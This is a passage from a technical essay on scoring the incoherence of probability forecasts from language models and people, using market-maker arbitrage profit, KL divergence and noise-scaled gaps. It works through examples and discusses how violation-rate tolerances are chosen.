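The denominator is 1 when the forecaster gives both sides the same probability, and it approaches 0 as one side nears certainty, so the same gap produces a larger V near certainty. The pair (0.89, 0.01) has a V of 0.057, nearly six times that of (0.5, 0.6), which has the same gap.

The paraphrase formula also covers a violated consequence check. In the Donbass example, where the forecasts are 0.8 for the 75% threshold and 0.6 for the 70% threshold, the arbitrageur moves both prices to 0.71 and guarantees a profit of 0.049. If Russia ends up with between 70% and 75%, both trades win and the profit is 0.54, but the guaranteed minimum is still 0.049. When the forecasts satisfy the inequality, V is zero.

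### Conditional questions and called-off bets

The question "will B happen, given A?" has no answer if A doesn't happen. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, describe how de Finetti handled this by giving a bet on B given A zero value if A fails. Paleka and colleagues do the same by resolving the conditional question to "none", so the arbitrageur neither gains nor loses on it.

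Suppose the forecaster gives a to A, b to "B given A", and c to "A and B". The arbitrageur moves the three prices to p, q and pq, which satisfy the check, and three outcomes are possible:

- If A and B both happen, the profit is log(p/a) + log(q/b) + log(pq/c).
- If A happens without B, it is log(p/a) + log((1 − q)/(1 − b)) + log((1 − pq)/(1 − c)).
- If A does not happen, it is log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − pq)/(1 − c)), with no term for the called-off bet.

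Setting the three profits equal and solving gives

V = −2 log( √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) ).

If a forecaster answers 50% to every question, the arbitrageur raises the price of A to 0.577 and the price of "B given A" to 0.634, and lowers the price of "A and B" to 0.366.

| Outcome | Profit on A | Profit on "B given A" | Profit on "A and B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.144 | 0.237 | −0.312 | 0.069 |
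| A without B | 0.144 | −0.312 | 0.237 | 0.069 |
| Not A | −0.168 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.069 |

The conditional check reduces to a paraphrase check on "A and B". The formula above is the paraphrase formula applied to ab and c, the implied and stated probabilities of both events happening. The 50% forecaster has in effect given that question two answers, 25% and 50%. The same holds for the chained conditional check, with the product of the first three forecasts in place of ab. The implied probability is then only 12.5%, which raises the 50% forecaster's V to 0.185. Paleka and colleagues present the conditional check as a case that does not reduce to a paraphrase check. They try the reduction on A, comparing its forecast with c/b, the probability that the other two forecasts imply for A, and find that V depends on more than those two numbers.

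This simplification relies on the logarithm turning a product of probabilities into a sum. Hanson's case for logarithmic rules also rests partly on conditional bets. In his markets, a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged only if the rule is logarithmic.

### Computing V for the other checks

Paleka and colleagues found the algebra too unwieldy for the remaining checks, so they used a numerical method. It moves all the prices together in small steps, increasing the profit while keeping it equal in every outcome.

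A small rise in the price rᵢ raises the profit at a rate of 1/rᵢ in outcomes where event i happens and lowers it at a rate of 1/(1 − rᵢ) in outcomes where it doesn't. If the question is called off, the rate is 0. These rates form a matrix with one row for each outcome and one column for each question. At each step, the method multiplies the inverse of this matrix by a column of ones to find the price changes that raise the profit equally in all outcomes. It stops when the determinant reaches zero, because the matrix then has no inverse.

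With the two candidates, both prices fall together from 0.6. At a price of s, each further one-cent drop loses 1/s cents on the candidate who wins and earns 1/(1 − s) cents on the one who loses. The net gain from a one-cent drop is 0.83 cents at 0.6, 0.40 cents at 0.55, and zero at 0.5. The gains from 0.6 down to 0.5 add up to 0.041, or 4.1 cents.

A zero determinant indicates coherence because some weighting of the rows adds up to zero in every column. If none of the weights is negative, we can scale them to total 1 and treat them as probabilities of the outcomes. For an unconditional question i, let qᵢ be the total weight on outcomes in which the event happens. The column for that question gives qᵢ/rᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)/(1 − rᵢ), so rᵢ = qᵢ. The current prices therefore match this distribution.

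Inverting the matrix requires as many outcomes as questions. The seven equality checks meet this condition, but the three inequalities have more outcomes than questions. For those, one can keep only the outcomes that limit the profit, as in the Donbass example, or give the whole problem to a standard convex solver, because the profit in each outcome is a concave function of the new prices.

### The profit is also a distance

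Like the fixed-stake profit, V equals a distance to the nearest coherent forecast, but one that measures corrections by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single event with true probability q and stated probability p, this is

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is the average amount of logarithmic score that a forecaster gives up by stating p instead of q, and it is zero only when p = q. For unconditional questions,

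V(p) = min over coherent q of Σᵢ KL(qᵢ, pᵢ).

To see that V cannot be larger than this minimum, take any coherent forecast q and a distribution that produces it. Whatever prices r the arbitrageur chooses, the guaranteed profit is at most the average profit under that distribution, which is

Σᵢ [ qᵢ log(rᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) log((1 − rᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ)) ] = Σᵢ KL(qᵢ, pᵢ) − Σᵢ KL(qᵢ, rᵢ).

The last sum is never negative, so the guaranteed profit is at most Σᵢ KL(qᵢ, pᵢ). This bound holds for every coherent q, including the one with the smallest divergence.

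It remains to show that the arbitrageur can earn that much. Let q* be the coherent forecast with the smallest divergence, and suppose the arbitrageur moves the prices there. Describe an outcome by numbers vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1 if event i happens and 0 if not. Then KL(vᵢ, pᵢ) is simply the logarithmic penalty for the forecast pᵢ, and the arbitrageur's profit is the fall in the total penalty. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that in every outcome

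Σᵢ KL(vᵢ, pᵢ) − Σᵢ KL(vᵢ, q*ᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ KL(q*ᵢ, pᵢ).

The left side is the profit and the right side is the minimum divergence, so moving the prices to q* guarantees a profit of at least the minimum divergence. Together with the upper bound, this proves the equality.

The inequality holds because the coherent set is convex. Subtracting the right side from the left leaves Σᵢ (vᵢ − q*ᵢ)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the change in the log-odds of event i, which is also the number of tickets the arbitrageur buys on it. This sum is the initial rate at which the divergence from p changes along the straight path from q* to the corner v. Every point on that path is coherent, and no coherent point has a smaller divergence than q*, so the rate can't be negative. Predd and colleagues give a separate argument for forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, where the logarithmic penalty can be infinite.

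For the two candidates, q* is (0.5, 0.5), and each forecast contributes 0.0204 to the total of 0.041. The divergence for a conditional question is multiplied by the probability of its condition, because the bet is called off if the condition isn't met. For the 50% forecaster, the divergence for A is 0.012, the one for "B given A" is 0.036 × 0.577 = 0.021, and the one for "A and B" is 0.036. They add up to 0.069, the profit in the table.

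### Dominance, and what a sure profit says about a forecast

Predd and colleagues use their inequality to prove a more general result, the dominance theorem. Under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every outcome. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast scores at least as well in every outcome.

De Finetti had proved this for squared error by showing that the point in the coherent set nearest to an incoherent forecast is closer than that forecast to every corner of the set. According to Schervish and colleagues, he had misgivings about defining coherence through bets, because a forecaster might adjust the stated prices in anticipation of the opponent's views, whereas a scoring rule involves no opponent. Schervish and colleagues extend the result to conditional forecasts that score zero when their condition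 fails. They also show that under some discontinuous rules, an incoherent forecast has no coherent rival that does at least as well in every outcome.

V can therefore be interpreted without reference to trading. The two 60% forecasts have a V of 0.041, which means that revising them could have improved the forecaster's total logarithmic score by at least 0.041 whoever won, and no revision could have guaranteed a larger improvement.

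This partly answers Konek's objection that a smaller sure loss need not mean better forecasts. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of heads, but he gives 0.2 to both heads and tails, so his V is 0.446. If he raises both forecasts to 0.35, his logarithmic score improves by 0.352 however the coin lands. If he instead raises only his forecast for tails, to 0.5, his score improves by 0.639 on average but falls by 0.470 if the coin lands heads. Konek is right that the second move is better for someone who knows the chances. V measures how much someone who knows only that the forecasts conflict can improve the logarithmic score.

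Hess and Levine arrive at V without an arbitrageur. They measure a forecast's distance to the coherent set, using the result of Predd and colleagues to justify this measure, and with the logarithmic rule that distance equals V. Their formulas also describe the arbitrageur's trades. When exactly one of several events must happen, moving to the nearest coherent forecast shifts the log-odds of every event by the same amount, so the arbitrageur trades the same number of tickets on each.

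This differs from betting at fixed prices. With prices of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 on three such events, the best fixed-stake book leaves out the first event. Against the logarithmic market maker, the arbitrageur sells 1.18 tickets on each of the three. The prices drop to 0.033, 0.550 and 0.417, and V is 0.363. The lowest price falls least but never reaches zero, so the arbitrageur has no reason to leave that event out.

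Only KL(q, p) equals the profit against the logarithmic market maker, but Hess and Levine also consider the reversed version, KL(p, q). If each stated probability were the observed frequency in an equal number of independent trials, minimizing KL(p, q) would give the coherent forecast most likely to have produced those frequencies. For the answers 0.7 and 0.4 to one question, it gives the ordinary average, 0.55, and a score of 0.092, compared with 0.555 and 0.095 for V. The two versions agree closely when gaps are small.

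### What the choice of scale changes

The subsidy, w, and the base of the logarithm affect only the units of V. The subsidy sets how much money the market maker stands to lose, and Paleka and colleagues set it at $1 per question. Multiplying every profit by w multiplies V by w and doesn't change the best new prices. Using base 2 multiplies every V by 1.44, so the two 60% forecasts get 0.059 instead of 0.041. Neither choice can change which of two tuples is more incoherent, but a tolerance has to change with the units, so the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues allow would become 0.0144 in base 2.

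This holds only if every question has the same subsidy. If the answer of 0.7 had three times the subsidy of the answer of 0.4, the common price would be 63% instead of 55.5%. Paleka and colleagues use unequal subsidies in a program that revises a model's answer by arbitraging it against the model's answers to related questions. After each round, the revised answer gets a larger subsidy because it now reflects several markets.

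The choice of scoring rule has larger effects. V can be defined with any proper scoring rule, and the proof that the profit equals a distance still holds, but the distance depends on the rule. Under the quadratic rule, which penalizes squared error, moving the price of an event that happens from p₀ to p₁ earns (1 − p₀)² − (1 − p₁)². The distance is then the sum of the squared corrections. For a negation pair, the nearest coherent forecast corrects each side by δ/2, so the guaranteed profit is 2 × (δ/2)² = δ²/2.

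A violated consequence check gives the same result. Predd and colleagues use an example in which E cannot happen without F, but the forecaster gives 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F, a gap of 0.4. Moving both prices to 0.75 lowers the total squared error from 0.205 to 0.125 if both events happen, and from 1.205 to 1.125 if neither does. The profit is 0.08 in both cases and 0.48 if F happens without E, so the guaranteed profit is 0.08, which equals 0.4²/2.

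| Forecasts for A and not A | Gap (δ) | V, natural logarithm | V, base 2 | Profit under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.005 |

On negation pairs, the quadratic profit depends only on the gap, so it ranks forecasts exactly as the raw gap does and ignores how extreme the probabilities are. It scores the two 60% forecasts as four times as incoherent as (0.89, 0.01), while the logarithmic rule ranks (0.89, 0.01) as the worse pair. The sensitivity to errors near certainty therefore comes from the logarithm, not from moving prices alone. A tester who cares about the difference between a 1% risk and an 11% risk has a good reason to use the logarithmic rule. The quadratic rule is better for someone who cares equally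 about a ten-point error anywhere on the scale.

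## Counting violations beyond a tolerance

To compute a violation rate, a tester scores each tuple by its raw gap, L, V or G and counts the scores above the tolerance. The hardest part is choosing the tolerance, because a different choice can reverse the result of a comparison.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should not change the rating. They used random positions first, and then positions that a genetic algorithm had selected to make the ratings disagree.

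| Ratings differ by more than | Random positions | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The genetic algorithm appears to have failed with a tolerance of 0.05, since it found fewer violations than chance, but it found nine times as many as chance when the tolerance was 0.75.

### A fixed gap in probability

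The simplest tolerance is a fixed number of percentage points. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, count negation pairs that miss a total of 1 by more than 0.1, and use 0.05 for a version of the consequence check. Fluri and colleagues call a violation "strong" if its score is above 0.2. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on four checks, each with its own score between 0 and 1:

- For negation, the score is the gap.
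- For paraphrase, it is the largest difference between the answers to any two of four wordings.
- For quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, the model makes forecasts for five years between 2025 and 2040. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should be in. It is 0 for the right order and 1 for the reverse order.
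- For Bayes' rule, it is the square root of |P(A given B) × P(B) − P(B given A) × P(A)|. Both products should equal P(A and B).

The same tolerance of 0.2 is strict for some of these checks and lenient for others. A negation pair has to total more than 120% or less than 80% to count as a strong violation. For Bayes' rule, a ten-point error in one forecast can be enough. If a forecaster gives 50% to B, to "A given B" and to "B given A", but 40% to A, then P(A given B) × P(B) is 0.25 and P(B given A) × P(A) is 0.20, and the square root of the difference is 0.22. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the forecasts, not on the size of the gaps between them. If the forecast of Everest climbers for 2040 is below the one for 2036 but above the others, the score is 0.05 whether the drop is ten people or ten thousand. The 2040 forecast would have to fall below the one for 2028 to count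 as a strong violation.

A paraphrase check also finds more violations in the same forecaster when it uses more wordings. If answers vary only through normally distributed noise, for example, the largest difference among four of them is on average 1.8 times the difference between two.

GPT-4 had strong violations on 58.8% of the Bayes' rule tuples and 10.9% of the negation pairs, compared with 68.6% and 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The stronger model therefore improved much less on Bayes' rule than on negation. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. The comparison between models supports this suggestion, but some of the difference between the two checks comes from the square root.

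### A fixed profit

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the market-maker profit V reaches 0.01. They chose this threshold to match forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, which give a V of 0.0102. Forecasts of 50% and 59% give a V of 0.0082 and are not counted as a violation.

This rule allows a smaller gap when probabilities are near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 5% to A and 98% to "not A" passes with a V of 0.007. Raising "not A" to 99% increases V to 0.016, so the pair fails even though the gap is only 0.04.

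A tolerance for one kind of profit doesn't transfer to another. On a negation pair, a fixed-stake profit L of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 0.02, while a V of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 near even odds. A model that Andrews and Sarkar would record as reaching a profit of 0.01 could pass the market-maker test by a wide margin.

Someone who intended to bet could set the tolerance equal to the cost of placing the bets. Paleka and colleagues have no such cost, and say they simply had to pick a value.

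### A gap scaled by noise

The third kind of tolerance depends on how much the forecasts would vary by chance. Paleka and colleagues start from a null model in which the forecaster's only fault is noise. This forecaster simulates the world n times for each question and reports the fraction of runs in which the event happened. If the true probability is p, this fraction averages p and has variance p(1 − p)/n. With 400 runs, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points for a 50% event and 0.7 for a 2% event.

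The forecaster must run a separate batch of simulations for each question. Using the same 400 runs for A and "not A" would make the two fractions always add up to exactly 100%.

Let the forecast for A be a = p + ε₁ and the forecast for "not A" be b = (1 − p) + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the sampling errors. The true probabilities cancel, leaving

a + b − 1 = ε₁ + ε₂.

The errors are independent, so their variances add. The variance of the sum is p(1 − p)/n for the first forecast plus (1 − p)p/n for the second. The tester doesn't know p, so Paleka and colleagues substitute the stated probabilities, which gives a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) divided by √n. They leave √n out of the score, so that it does not depend on the assumed number of runs, and add a small constant:

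G = |a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 ).

The constant prevents division by zero when a forecaster is certain of everything. With it, answers of 100% to both A and "not A" score 31.6 instead of infinity. The value is 0.001 because the language-model forecasters in earlier work gave at most three digits for probabilities near 0 and 1.

The cut-off depends on n. A normally distributed error is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero, in either direction, 1% of the time. With n = 400, one standard deviation of the gap corresponds to a G of 1/√400 = 0.05, so the cut-off is 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129. Forecasts of 50% and 59% give G = 0.128 and pass, while 50% and 60% give 0.143 and fail. For the two candidates at 60% each, G is 0.288, or 5.8 standard deviations.

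The conditional check needs one more step because it multiplies forecasts. Let the true probabilities of A, "B given A" and "A and B" be a, b and c, with ab = c. With an error in each forecast, the difference between the two sides is

(a + ε₁)(b + ε₂) − (c + ε₃) = bε₁ + aε₂ − ε₃ + ε₁ε₂.

The last term is the product of two small errors and is much smaller than the others, so Paleka and colleagues drop it. An error in the forecast for A matters only in proportion to b, and one in the forecast for "B given A" in proportion to a. Adding the variances and again substituting the stated forecasts gives

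G = |ab − c| / √( b²a(1 − a) + a²b(1 − b) + c(1 − c) + 0.001 ).

For the forecaster who answers 50% to everything, the numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is 0.613, so G is 0.41, more than three times the cut-off.

### What the cut-off of 0.129 assumes

Paleka and colleagues chose the figure of 400 runs so that G would reject roughly the same simple examples as the profit rule. They did not measure any forecaster's noise, which they leave to future work. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore holds only for a forecaster as noisy as the null model.

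If the real noise is twice as large as the model assumes, 2.58 of the model's standard deviations are only 1.29 real standard deviations, and a normally distributed error exceeds that 20% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of noise.

| Real noise relative to the null model | Equivalent number of runs | Standard deviation of a 50% forecast | Tuples flagged through noise alone |
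|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,600 | 1.25 points | Almost none |
| Equal | 400 | 2.5 points | 1% |
| 1.5 times | 178 | 3.75 points | 9% |
| Twice | 100 | 5 points | 20% |
| Three times | 44 | 7.5 points | 39% |

A violation rate of 20% could therefore mean that a fifth of the forecasts are seriously inconsistent, or that the forecaster is coherent apart from random noise with a standard deviation of about five points. Very high rates are harder to explain by noise alone. For noise to produce the 61% rate that o1-mini reached on negation pairs, its answers near 50% would need a standard deviation of almost 13 points.

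The null model also assumes that noise is largest near 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 100%. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found this pattern after asking four models from OpenAI and Meta each question five times. The variance of the answers formed an inverted U when plotted against their average. The larger models varied less, so no single n can be right for all of them. If the noise were instead 2.5 points at every probability, the 0.129 rule would flag a coherent forecaster about a quarter of the time on events with a 5% chance.

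The null model also understates the error in conditional forecasts, because it assumes that "B given A" is estimated from the same n runs as any other question. A forecaster who simulates the world 400 times can estimate B given A only from the runs in which A happens, which is about 40 runs if A has a 10% chance. If B given A has a 50% chance, the larger error raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to a little over 2%.

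### Checks where only one direction counts

On inequality checks, Paleka and colleagues give a score of zero to any tuple of forecasts that satisfies the inequality. If A implies B but the forecast for A is higher than the forecast for B, they score the pair as if the two forecasts should have been equal.

For the "and" check, they score the lower and upper limits separately and keep the larger score. In the earlier example, with 70% for A, 60% for B and 20% for "A and B", the forecast for "A and B" is 0.1 below the lower limit of 30%. This comparison uses all three noisy forecasts, so G is 0.1/√(0.21 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.001) = 0.128, and the tuple just passes. If the forecast for "A and B" is 70% instead, it exceeds the upper limit of 60% by the same 0.1. That comparison uses only the forecasts for B and "A and B", so G is 0.149 and the tuple fails.

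False alarms are rarer on inequalities. If A and B are equally likely, noise puts A's forecast above B's only half the time, so the consequence check flags the null model's forecaster 0.5% of the time instead of 1%. If A has a 30% chance and B a 50% chance, the check almost never flags it. Paleka and colleagues use a threshold of 2.58 for every check, but mention that later work might choose another value for one-sided tests.

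The violation rate on an inequality therefore depends on how far apart the two events' probabilities are. Suppose a forecaster's answers have a standard deviation of 5 points and the tester allows no tolerance. The forecaster fails the consequence check half the time if A and B are equally likely, but only 8% of the time if B is 10 points more likely than A. A tester could lower the rate by choosing events whose probabilities are further apart.

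### Measuring the noise

A tester can measure the noise instead of assuming it by asking each question more than once. Li and colleagues did this in the audit that Kato cites, which tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They sent every question twice in separate requests. For each negation pair, they calculated how much each question's answer changed from the first request to the second, added the two changes, and divided the absolute value of the sum by √2.

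Dividing by √2 corrects for the fact that the difference between two noisy sums has twice the variance of one sum. If each answer has variance v, then a + b has variance 2v, and the change in a + b between the two rounds has variance 4v. Dividing that change by √2 brings the variance back to 2v, so the result estimates the gap that a coherent forecaster with the same noise would show. The correction is exact for normally distributed noise and approximate for Jev, which answers to two decimal places.

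The average noise floor was 0.013. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is 0.8 standard deviations, so this implies a standard deviation of 0.016, and multiplying by 2.58 gives a tolerance of 0.042. The fixed tolerance of 0.1 is about six standard deviations, so for Jev it requires a far larger gap than necessary and excludes many gaps that repeat noise is unlikely to explain.

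With more repeats, a tester can separate the noise from real differences between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total variance of a model's results into the variance of the expected result across questions and the average variance among repeated answers to the same question, and only the second part counts as noise here.

Noise can cause many tuples to be flagged even when it accounts for a small share of the variance in forecasts. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses. If a set of probability forecasts had the same split and an overall standard deviation of 25 points, the remaining 4% of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 5 points. That is twice the null model's standard deviation near even odds, so about 20% of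 the tuples near even odds would be flagged because of noise alone.

Averaging several answers reduces the noise, so the average of four answers from a forecaster with the equivalent of 100 runs is as precise as one answer from a forecaster with the equivalent of 400. A gap that remains after averaging is likely to be systematic. When Li and colleagues averaged Jev's two answers, its gap hardly changed, from 0.064 to 0.063. But if users will see only one answer, the averaged score makes the forecaster look more consistent than it will be in use.

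Repeating a question word for word also doesn't measure the effect of wording. Li and colleagues asked Jev about the same event as "not X" and as "Y or Z", where X, Y and Z were the only options, and the answers differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the negation gap. Without a paraphrase check, they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from sensitivity to wording rather than a failure of logic. Fluri and colleagues asked the exact same question four times and applied their paraphrase score to the answers. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

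### The floor set by rounding

Rounding alone creates gaps. A forecaster who answers in whole percentages can be off by half a percentage point on each question, so the gap can reach 0.01 on a negation pair and 0.02 on the and-or check, which has four questions.

L has a similar limit, but V does not, because it is very sensitive near certainty. Suppose a coherent forecaster believes that A has a 0.5% chance and "not A" a 99.5% chance, and rounds these up to 1% and 100%. V is then −log 0.99 = 0.01005, just above the tolerance of 0.01. Asking for one more decimal place avoids this false alarm.

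Coarser rounding can hide inconsistency as well as create it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave 5% or 95% in 70% of its written answers. These values add up to 100%, so a model that answers this way can have a gap of exactly zero on many pairs and a very large gap on the rest. Qwen's gap exceeded 0.1 on 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, although its average gap was almost twice as large as Jev's.

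### Human judgement as probability theory plus noise

Psychologists have long counted how often people's judgments violate probability theory. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The usual explanation is that people rely on rules of thumb instead of probability theory.

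Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that noise can explain much of this. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting how many of m remembered episodes contain it, and misreads each episode with probability d. If the true proportion is p, the average estimate is p + d − 2dp. With d = 0.05, the average estimate is 14% for an event with a 10% chance and 86% for one with a 90% chance. The noise pulls estimates towards 50% as well as scattering them.

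These biases cancel on the negation and and-or checks, whose terms are balanced, so the average signed gap is zero. On the "but" check, P(A) + P(B but not A) exceeds P(A or B) by d on average, because one side has two terms and the other has one. With d = 0.05, 100 remembered episodes and a tolerance of 0.05, a normal approximation gives violation rates of about 10% on negation, 25% on and-or and 50% on "but". Dividing by the expected spread, as G does, would correct for the extra questions in the and-or check but would not remove the bias in the "but" check.

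The model also implies that people should rate "A and B" above A at most half the time. Error is most likely to reverse the two estimates when the events are almost equally likely, and even then it does so only half the time. In two experiments with questions about Irish weather, participants made this mistake in 49% and 46% of cases. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rate in the Linda experiment to features of the task. The 50% limit also depends on their assumption, which they describe as somewhat unrealistic, that people recall A and "A and B" equally accurately.

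The and-or results show how different an average and a count of violations can be. In the first experiment, the signed gap averaged 0.66 points on a 100-point scale over 996 sets of estimates, very close to the predicted zero, but the standard deviation was 27.1 points. If the gaps were normally distributed, about 70% of them would exceed a tolerance of 10 points in either direction. A tester who looked only at the violation rate would miss that the errors cancel on average.

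The second experiment supports the model less clearly. The average was −3.90 points for the and-or check and 3.82 for another balanced check. Costello and Watts combine the two and get an average of almost exactly zero, but each average alone is more than three standard errors from zero if the 594 values for each check are treated as independent. The differences between people are better evidence. Participants whose unbalanced checks implied a higher d also ranked "A and B" above A more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

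Zhu and Griffiths found the same dependence on unbalanced terms in language models. They prefer a different explanation, the Bayesian Sampler, in which a person or model draws N samples and combines them with a prior belief centred on 50%. With a prior of strength β, the average gap on the "but" check is β/(N + 2β), which plays the same role as d. The variance is proportional to p(1 − p), whereas in the simple model of Costello and Watts it is d(1 − d)/m at every probability. The inverted U fits the sampler better, though Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the models' responses do not clearly distinguish between the two theories. A respondent who gave 50% to every question would also produce gaps on the unbalanced checks, so those gaps alone do not prove that noise is the cause.

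### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

The usual objection to violation rates is that the tester chooses the tolerance and so partly determines the result. One way to address this is to report the rate at several tolerances, as in the chess table. If the rate is plotted against every possible tolerance, the area under the curve equals the average score. That area is 0.02 both for the earlier forecaster with ten gaps of 0.02 and for the one with a single gap of 0.2. The full curves show how the two forecasters differ, but the tester still has to decide which part of the curve matters.

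Testers can justify a particular tolerance by measuring noise. They choose a rate of false alarms, such as 1%, and work out the tolerance from repeated answers. But this is generous to erratic forecasters. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the tolerance on a negation pair is 2.58 × √2 × 0.1 = 0.36, so forecasts of 50% for an event and 85% for its negation would pass. Fluri and colleagues say that a model that often contradicts itself through randomness alone should not be trusted when the stakes are high. A tolerance based on noise is suitable for detecting systematic inconsistencies, but not for deciding whether to rely on a single answer.

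If the count is meant to show how often incoherence could change a decision, the tolerance should come from that decision. Suppose a homeowner will buy flood insurance if the chance of a flood is above 10%. A forecaster who gives 8% to a flood and 88% to no flood has a gap of only 0.04, but the second answer implies a 12% chance of a flood, so the homeowner's choice depends on which question they ask. A forecaster who gives 40% to each has a gap of 0.2, but both answers lead the homeowner to buy. Li and colleagues report a count of this kind, of how often a model puts a statement and its negation on the same side of 50%. A system that acts on anything above 50% would then accept both or reject both. A cut-off chosen this way is not arbitrary, but the resulting rate applies only to people who face the same decision.

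## Where the two kinds of score agree and disagree on one tuple

The market-maker profit V comes from betting and the noise-scaled gap G comes from a statistical test, but on many tuples they measure nearly the same thing. When the gap is small and no question is conditional, G² is about twice V. The two scores disagree mainly when a forecast is very close to 0% or 100%, or when the tuple contains a conditional question.

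### Why G² is about twice V

The relation follows from the two definitions for any linear check, meaning one that only adds and subtracts forecasts. The negation, paraphrase, and-or and "but" checks are linear, and so are the three inequality checks when a forecaster violates them.

V equals the smallest total KL divergence between the forecasts and a coherent alternative. If a forecast p needs only a small correction x, its divergence is about x²/(2p(1 − p)). Write sᵢ for pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and S for the sum of the sᵢ over all the questions. To close a gap of δ, the sizes of the corrections must add up to δ. The total is smallest when a little more correction would cost the same on every question, which happens when each correction is proportional to sᵢ, so that xᵢ = δsᵢ/S. This gives

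V ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ²/(2sᵢ) = δ²/(2S).

G divides the gap by √(S + 0.001). Without the small constant, G ≈ δ/√S, and therefore

G² ≈ δ²/S ≈ 2V.

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 on a negation pair, S is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the approximation gives V ≈ 0.01/0.98 = 0.0102, which matches the exact formula to four decimal places. G is 0.143, and half its square is also 0.0102. Hess and Levine's small-gap approximation for negation pairs is a special case of this one, because its denominator, (1 − a + b)(1 + a − b), is close to 2S when a and b nearly add up to 1.

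The quantity p(1 − p) appears in G as the variance of a single simulated run and in V as the speed at which trading moves the price. Buying a hundredth of a ticket from the logarithmic market maker raises a price of 50 cents by a quarter of a cent, but raises a price of 1 cent by only a hundredth of a cent. The arbitrageur can therefore trade far more before the opportunity disappears when the price is near 0 or 1.

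The two tolerances that Paleka and colleagues set are close but not equal. The tolerance for V is 0.01, which by this relation corresponds to a G of √0.02 ≈ 0.141. The tolerance for G is 0.129, which corresponds to a V of 0.0083. A tuple with a V between 0.0083 and 0.01 therefore passes under V but fails under G.

### Seven worked cases

In the table, a tuple fails under V at 0.01 or more, and under G above 0.129. L is the fixed-stake profit.

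| Check and forecasts | Gap | L | V | G | Under V | Under G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: A 0.5; not A 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0102 | 0.143 | Fail | Fail |
| Negation: A 0.89; not A 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 | Fail | Fail |
| But: A 0.2; B but not A 0.2; A or B 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0086 | 0.132 | Pass | Fail |
| Paraphrase: 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01005 | 0.096 | Fail | Pass |
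| Paraphrase: 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.005 | 0.0081 | 0.094 | Pass | Pass |
| Conditional: A 0.1; B given A 0.5; A and B 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.0070 | 0.140 | Pass | Fail |
| And-or: A 0.5; B 0.5; A and B 0.6; A or B 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0 | Fail | Pass |

The two negation pairs have the same gap and the same L, but (0.89, 0.01) scores much higher than (0.5, 0.6) under both V and G. The difference in V comes mostly from the number of tickets the arbitrageur can trade, because the profit margin on each pair of tickets starts at 10 cents in both cases and shrinks to nothing. On (0.5, 0.6), the arbitrageur sells 0.20 of a ticket on each side before the prices become coherent. On (0.89, 0.01), the arbitrageur buys 1.25 tickets on each side, which moves the prices to 0.966 and 0.034.

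The approximation is less accurate on (0.89, 0.01), where half of G² is 0.046 and underestimates V, which is 0.057. As the arbitrageur pushes both prices further towards the ends of the scale, each ticket moves them less. The small-gap formula ignores this because it uses p(1 − p) at the opening prices. When the gap is very large, half of G² can instead overestimate V. For answers of 0.05 and 0.95 to the same question, V is 1.66 and half of G² is about 4.2. Both are far enough past the cut-offs that the verdict is clear, but a tester who averages the scores will get different results from V and G.

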